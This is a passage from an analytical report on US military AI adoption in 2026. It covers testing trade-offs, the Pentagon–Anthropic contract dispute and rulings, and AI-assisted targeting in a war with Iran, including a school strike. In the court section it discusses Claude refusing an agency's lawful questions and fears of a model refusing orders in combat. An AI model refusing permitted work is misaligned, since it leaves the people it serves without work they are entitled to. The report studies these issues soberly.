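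The office assistant is less valuable and more likely to fail than the targeting tool, but it should be released untested because its failures do little harm. Hegseth's view that delay is the greater risk is right for the office assistant but not for the targeting tool.

Hegseth tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". Under the rule, this means using the wartime value of 30 in peacetime, which would lead an official to skip a test worth keeping. A defender could reasonably argue that war may come without warning, and that a tool still in testing on the first day is no help. American forces were fighting Iran within two months of the memorandum. But with these numbers, skipping the test would be justified only if the chance of war during the three months exceeded one in three.

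War can also make failure more harmful, because a faulty targeting tool does more damage when commanders use it for hundreds of strikes a day. If the harm tripled along with the value, the expected loss would be 150 against a gain of 90, so the test would still be worth keeping in wartime.

The last row of the table shows that a faster test can be worth keeping when a slower one is not. If the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make each test take longer, skipping tests will look more attractive.

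The result also depends on whose losses the official counts. If half the harm from a targeting error falls on foreign civilians and the Pentagon ignores that half, the peacetime loss drops from 50 to 25 and the official skips the test. The added chance of failure from skipping the test is the hardest number to find, because the test is often the best way to estimate it. The Pentagon can learn something from how similar systems have performed, but only if someone has kept records.

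### Where the months go

Skipping a test saves time only if the test is holding up the programme. Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that it is secure enough. Getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services, according to Courtney, and the Army may need a separate authorisation for equipment in the field. If a six-month authorisation process runs alongside a three-month test, dropping the test saves no time.

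Other evidence suggests that testing is one cause of delay among many. In a survey of Pentagon IT leaders, described in MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, 44 per cent blamed stalled projects on insufficient cybersecurity planning, 43 per cent on governance and compliance, and 39 per cent on a lack of funding. The governance figure gives some support to the premise that compliance requirements slow adoption. Yet only 27 per cent of the respondents' organisations had an approved framework for governing AI, so some projects may have stalled because there were no clear rules to comply with. In the same survey, 37 per cent named validating models in classified environments as a major technical obstacle, and better test facilities would make this easier.

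The GAO has also argued that better testing could make procurement faster. It compared the Pentagon's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and found that the companies involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. A fault is cheaper to fix in a design than in a finished weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five, and rejected one, as MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports.

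Hegseth's case against slow procurement is nonetheless strong. In his speech, he complained of waiting a decade for weapons that arrive years late at ten times the proper cost. Delays can also get troops killed. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq asked for more than 1,000 vehicles with hulls shaped to deflect mine blasts. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs killed many Americans in more vulnerable vehicles. Marine Corps officials had shelved the request, so testing had little to do with that delay.

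Some gains in speed come from ordinary reorganisation and involve no safety trade-off. The Pentagon's AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, moved under Michael in August 2025. Some analysts feared that this would sideline it, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said the office could now concentrate on delivering tools because, for example, it no longer had to run its own business office (in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)).

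Supporters of early fielding also argue that real use reveals faults that laboratory testing would miss. Finding faults this way works well when many people use a system and can see its mistakes. If a chatbot invents a regulation, one of a million users will probably notice. It works less well for targeting, because the crew that launches a missile may never learn who was in the building. The system can then repeat an error for months without anyone correcting it.

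### The first months of the strategy

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy, with a version of Google's Gemini. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites Michael as saying that its users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. That is fast growth, especially for the Pentagon. But the figures don't measure how much each person uses the service, so someone who tried it once may count as much as someone who relies on it every day.

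Michael's favourite example of the time AI saves is drafting the reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress. According to Fortune (2026), he told an audience that a draft that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 150 full-time staff. That would be useful, but it is a tiny part of the Pentagon's workload and does little to change the balance with China. Congress also relies on these reports to supervise the Pentagon, so someone still has to check the drafts for made-up figures.

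The combat projects are harder to follow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' progress. Some demonstrations may have taken place in secret. Six months was an ambitious target, and missing it by a few weeks would not mean the projects had failed. But Hegseth had promised measurable results, and unless the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders cannot judge whether his methods made the projects faster.

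### The GAO's ten projects

The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies its own principles for AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February that year, according to the review, and the GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow six "responsible AI" tenets the Pentagon adopted in 2021. The tenets include overseeing AI across the department, verifying that it works and monitoring it in use.

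Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reports. This is partly good news, since a team that found no risks may not have looked for any. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if nobody has written down that a targeting tool must warn its operator when its output is uncertain, testers may never check for the warning. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo rather than a formal instruction, though officials understood them to be important.

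The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the services could discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four of the organisations that the GAO surveyed had difficulties that more cooperation could have eased.

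Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was reorganising. Yet in January Hegseth had ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster. Money cannot have been the main obstacle either. Even at $300,000 each, seven people would cost $2.1 million a year, and Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI* mentions that Trump has called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027.

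The review shows that the Pentagon was still struggling to apply its existing principles when Hegseth told it to go faster. Many of these problems began before 2026, and the council's long gap started under Biden, so the review cannot establish how his strategy has affected safety.

The GAO and Hegseth also disagree about what those principles are for. The Pentagon reasoned in its 2022 plan that people adopt AI sooner when they trust it, and the GAO still argues on that basis. In the January strategy, "responsible AI" means models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. A model could satisfy both conditions and still be unreliable. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and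 Chris Coons, had complained in a letter on 21 September that agencies were putting speed ahead of effective governance.

### Testing models that change every month

Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built anything adequate in their place. The Pentagon used to test a system once and then use it for years. That suits a program that performs one task and stays the same, but a generative model performs many tasks, and its developer keeps replacing it. A full test that took three months would end two months after the 30-day deadline, and by then the developer may have released another model.

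Leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions on HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025. Newer models may do better, but the wide range is a good reason to test each one on the task the Pentagon intends it for. Without such tests, operators may trust confident answers too much, or lose trust in the tool and stop using it.

The White House repeated the one-month target in its June memorandum. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither named an office to make sure the AI was reliable nor directed any money to the work.

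Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes matching the length of a review to the danger a tool poses. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automatic checks within 72 hours. Tools for maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review, in which one service would build on another's tests. Autonomous weapons and targeting tools would go through the full process, where developers must present evidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. This follows the same logic as the break-even rule, because it saves time on tools whose mistakes would do less harm and keeps full testing for the most dangerous ones.

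The middle tier would also remove much duplication. At present, if the Air Force certifies software that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start again and don't have to read the Air Force's results. The Navy would still need some new tests, since salt water and ships' engines produce different faults, but common standards would let it focus on those differences.

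Courtney would make one part of testing stricter by having testers deliberately attack every model before it goes into service. The Pentagon checks AI performance separately from its security rules, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to deceive. He also wants projects to keep checking models afterwards, because Hegseth's monthly reports concentrate on new systems rather than on old ones whose accuracy may be slipping.

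He admits he has not estimated what his plan would cost, and he expects the services to resist giving up control of their own tests. The plan would also require changing the 30-day rule. Hegseth set one deadline for both uses, whereas under this plan the same model could reach GenAI.mil in three days but need months of testing before a targeting system could use it.

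## February to November 2026: the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can keep limits on its technology when officials insist that national security requires dropping them.

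### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put any-lawful-use terms into every AI contract.

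Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two exceptions. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was about timing and safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to American defence, but that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

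He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Because that is legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Autonomous weapons raise the same problem, because Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy. Under an any-lawful-use contract, the Pentagon can change the limit by rewriting its own directive.

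The Pentagon held that a supplier may not decide which lawful operations go ahead. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The best argument for his view is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

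Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had two practical complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. The first complaint is more serious, because no commander would want to call a company during an attack. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by declining the exceptions and using other software for the two prohibited purposes.

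"Veto" also overstates what Anthropic could do. It had no technical way to enforce its usage policy and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. If Anthropic had found out that the Pentagon broke the terms, it could at most have complained, sued or ended the contract.

### The orders and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to impose a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and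 the other that it was indispensable. The threats are not strictly incompatible, because a customer may worry most about a supplier it cannot replace.

Trump's order on 27 February gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon and Google, which sell services to the Pentagon, from continuing to supply Anthropic with computing power. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order this.

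On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On the morning of 4 March, when Anthropic received its letter, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

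The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Anthropic could also afford to lose the Pentagon's business. Its agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was less than 1 per cent of the annualised revenue Anthropic reported in February, which was $14 billion and had passed $47 billion by May, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

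### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The laws also define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains across the government |
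| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the court require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March. In August she ruled that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open argument over contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The under secretary for intelligence should have produced the risk assessment,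 but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority wrote, in a passage that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's later petition. The majority agreed that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. Both rulings can be right on this point because the two laws are worded differently.

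The court relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that lives would be lost if the model refused during a battle. That fear deserves to be taken seriously, since troops can't rely on a tool that refuses lawful orders in combat. Lawfare, which criticised the designation from the start, also accepted that there were some concerns about Claude's reliability.

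But the evidence was thin. The refusals appear to be the ones Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic helped fix the problem. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the court's reasoning could apply to them too. The best protection against a refusal in battle is to test the model on military tasks beforehand. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers do test each new Claude model before use.

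Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

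The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the different wording of the two laws cannot explain why. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that officials had kept doing business with the company through years of advocacy for AI safety. Hegseth's post supports both accounts, because he complained about the terms and about "sanctimonious rhetoric". The majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

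On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court appears not to have decided by early December.

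Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that it may choose any supplier it likes, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case is about whether the government can also stop its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

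### Troops on one side, China on the other

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban. Trump wrote that Anthropic was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and Hegseth said that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh the lives of troops on the battlefield. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later dropped that claim because Anthropic has no access to deployed models. War with Iran began within days of the ban, and American forces used Claude in it.

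The war also influenced the courts. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. This applies the risk premise to a real war instead of a future one with China, which makes it more urgent. However, nobody has publicly identified an operation that failed, or a soldier who died, because of Anthropic's two limits. Amodei wrote in February that, to his knowledge, the limits had not held up the military's use of Claude.

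Anthropic's side made more use of the rivalry with China. Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had campaigned for chip controls to protect America's lead. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google told the California court that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Staff of the two companies also supported Anthropic in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials argued in October that Anthropic's position strengthens the American edge in AI.

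The ban could help China by weakening a leading American laboratory or by discouraging other companies from working with the Pentagon. So far there is little sign of either. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and May, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. Other developers signed agreements with the Pentagon. A company with a useful product could still stay away later if it decides that a failed negotiation might drive away its other customers.

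A separate government order did more immediate harm to the availability of American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to Harris and Cho, the restrictions ended on 30 June.

### The Air Force and the National Security Agency

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it wrote again, telling them to disregard the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which reports both letters, calls the episode another example of "chaos and contradictions". The article does not explain the reversal, but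 Claude was built into many other companies' products, so a contractor might have had to replace several of them in about six weeks.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon and intercepts foreign communications, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

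That is the race argument used against the ban. If other models are as good as Anthropic's, the Pentagon can buy those, and Anthropic's limits slow it down very little. If Anthropic's models are better, the ban reduces American capability. A defender of the ban would answer that the second case is the dangerous one, because a military that depends on a single supplier has to accept whatever terms that supplier sets next. That is a good reason to develop alternatives, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude before the alternatives are ready.

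The Pentagon seems to have found replacements for most purposes. An unnamed official said the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for work on its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker. He still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions in the court record.

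Cybersecurity remained the exception. At the start of December, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

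### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

OpenAI claims to have kept limits very similar to Anthropic's. In a statement of principles on 8 July, it said its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no high-stakes automated decisions and "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon granted OpenAI roughly the same limits it blacklisted Anthropic for requesting.

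The contract language that OpenAI published at the end of February suggests how this was possible. It allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to the rules the Pentagon already has to follow, and it becomes weaker if the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause on domestic surveillance in early March. It also said it would run its models on its own cloud with its own safety systems, which could give it more practical control than Anthropic's terms did. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer, but his criticism would be fair if applied to the wording of the weapons clause.

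Less is public about the limits in Google's and xAI's contracts. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, so it had no such public promise to defend.

Employees objected, but with less effect than in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the uses Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Both companies kept their agreements. The Pentagon had needed to look for another contractor after losing Google in 2018, but by 2026 it had several frontier developers to choose from. Hegseth told Amodei that none of the others had ever raised Amodei's concerns.

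### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that promise in the new version, and would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

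Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace and the world would be no safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Critics answered that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, and that the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

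No public evidence shows that the Pentagon forced the change, although the timing is suggestive. The policy covers which models Anthropic builds, while the dispute was about how a customer may use them. Two days after the change, Anthropic kept its two exceptions at the risk of losing the contract.

The competitor that prevents a pause may also be American. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic estimated in late November that it was six to 12 months ahead of the big Chinese developers, and that only a few months often separate the leading American ones. Anthropic's nearest rivals are therefore companies such as OpenAI and Google, and Congress could require them to pause on the same terms.

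Anthropic has since slowed down, though no pledge required it to. On 30 November Amodei, who was by then calling for an industry-wide slowdown, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported. By the company's estimate, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China.

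## 2026: military AI in the Iran war and the record of errors

On 28 February 2026, a day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces planned many of their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which had grown out of Project Maven and still ran on Anthropic's Claude. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, tests the advantage premise in a real war. It also tests the risk premise, because American missiles hit a school on the first day. The evidence is incomplete because the Pentagon has published how many targets it struck but not how often it hit the wrong target.

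### From a sensor to a proposed target

Palantir, a data company, builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its main functions, which work roughly in this order:

1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and documents. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
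2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in the pictures, as Project Maven's first software did.
3. An analyst checks the labels and can correct them.
4. The software shows the results on a single map, together with friendly forces and civilian populations.
5. A language model answers questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action.
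6. The software compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit a target by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Claude became Maven's language model in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets of one type, such as missile batteries, in order of importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike. Claude could therefore influence which targets an officer saw first and how strong the case for each one looked, although a person still had to give the order.

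Fixed sites, such as bases, usually come instead from a list that Central Command has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. People review the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based this account on former officers, who described normal practice, not what happened in February. Trump told *Time* in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. No published figure shows how long people spent on each target.

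### Scale and speed

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports the number of targets that Central Command announced it had struck on the first day, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* covers the first 13 days. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* describes a sworn statement in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure for four days. The government was using his statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so he had a reason to stress how much the armed forces need AI.

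Claims about the time AI saved have weaker sources. One comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Another comes from an interview with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | Official | Central Command |
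| More than 2,000 munitions used on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, with Maven's help | Official, under oath | Stanley |
| About 6,000 targets struck in 13 days | Official | Department of Defense |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Official | White House, in Klare |
| Maven and Claude generated and ranked about 1,000 targets for the first day | Reported | *Washington Post*, in Kane and Chaudhry |
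| Much of the work on target lists took minutes instead of hours | Reported | Bloomberg, in Zee News |
| One person did in two weeks what took 50 to 100 people six months in 2003, for twice as many targets | Company claim | Palantir, in Democracy Now! |
| All the targets were legitimate military ones | Disputed | The White House claims it; news media found destroyed civilian buildings |

Taken literally, Sankar's comparison means that each target needed less than a thousandth of the labour it needed in 2003. That is believable only if most of the research had already been done for Central Command's list. This earlier research would also explain how Maven could "generate" 1,000 targets in a day, since much of that work may have been sorting and ranking sites that people had chosen years before.

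According to CSIS, a team of about 20 people using Maven in an army exercise in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The exercise measured efficiency, and the team did not face enemy fire or data jamming.

AI's effect on the number of strikes is less clear. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the opening attack was nearly twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, when American forces had no such system. Forces need aircraft and missiles as well as targets, so a tenfold gain in planning can produce a much smaller increase in strikes. But Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the opening strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, would have been almost impossible at that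 speed and scale without AI.

Use of Maven rose steeply during the campaign. At one point it reached about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That is roughly what 80,000 heavy users of a commercial chatbot would use. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced. In his sworn statement, Stanley also praised xAI's Grok for making Maven more efficient, but the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions, as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out.

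As the war went on, finding targets stopped being the main problem. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Cooper was reportedly telling Washington by July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and keeping most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

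This supports a modest version of the advantage premise. AI let a small staff run a very large air campaign, and it helped most in the first days. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven can't fairly be blamed for that, because targeting systems don't set a war's aims. But a count of targets is not enough to show that faster adoption would bring victory.

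### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show by 2016 a wall separated it from the compound.

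Officials familiar with the investigation told reporters that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database (Zee News, *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*). Others reviewed the building later without updating the database. CNN's sources say that senior commanders then bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did not look at the site before the attack. Hegseth had cut those teams, and Politico reported that Central Command's own team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one.

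Accounts of AI's role in the error differ. In March officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

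These accounts are compatible. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that Claude proposed the school as a target. Analysts put the compound on a list and failed to correct the entry, and other staff then trusted the software to catch the mistake. The software may not have been able to, since Palantir added tools for rechecking old intelligence only after the strike. If the reports are right, AI contributed to the deaths because people expected too much of it. But almost everything known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

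Commanders who skip a warning for expediency are applying the risk premise to a single target. By the logic of the break-even rule, they gained very little here, because the compound could not move and they could have struck it a day later, after someone had looked at a recent photograph. There is a military case for hitting everything at once, since a naval base left alone on the first day might send out boats or missiles. But that does not excuse the failure to check the compound in the years before the war, when a check would have delayed nothing.

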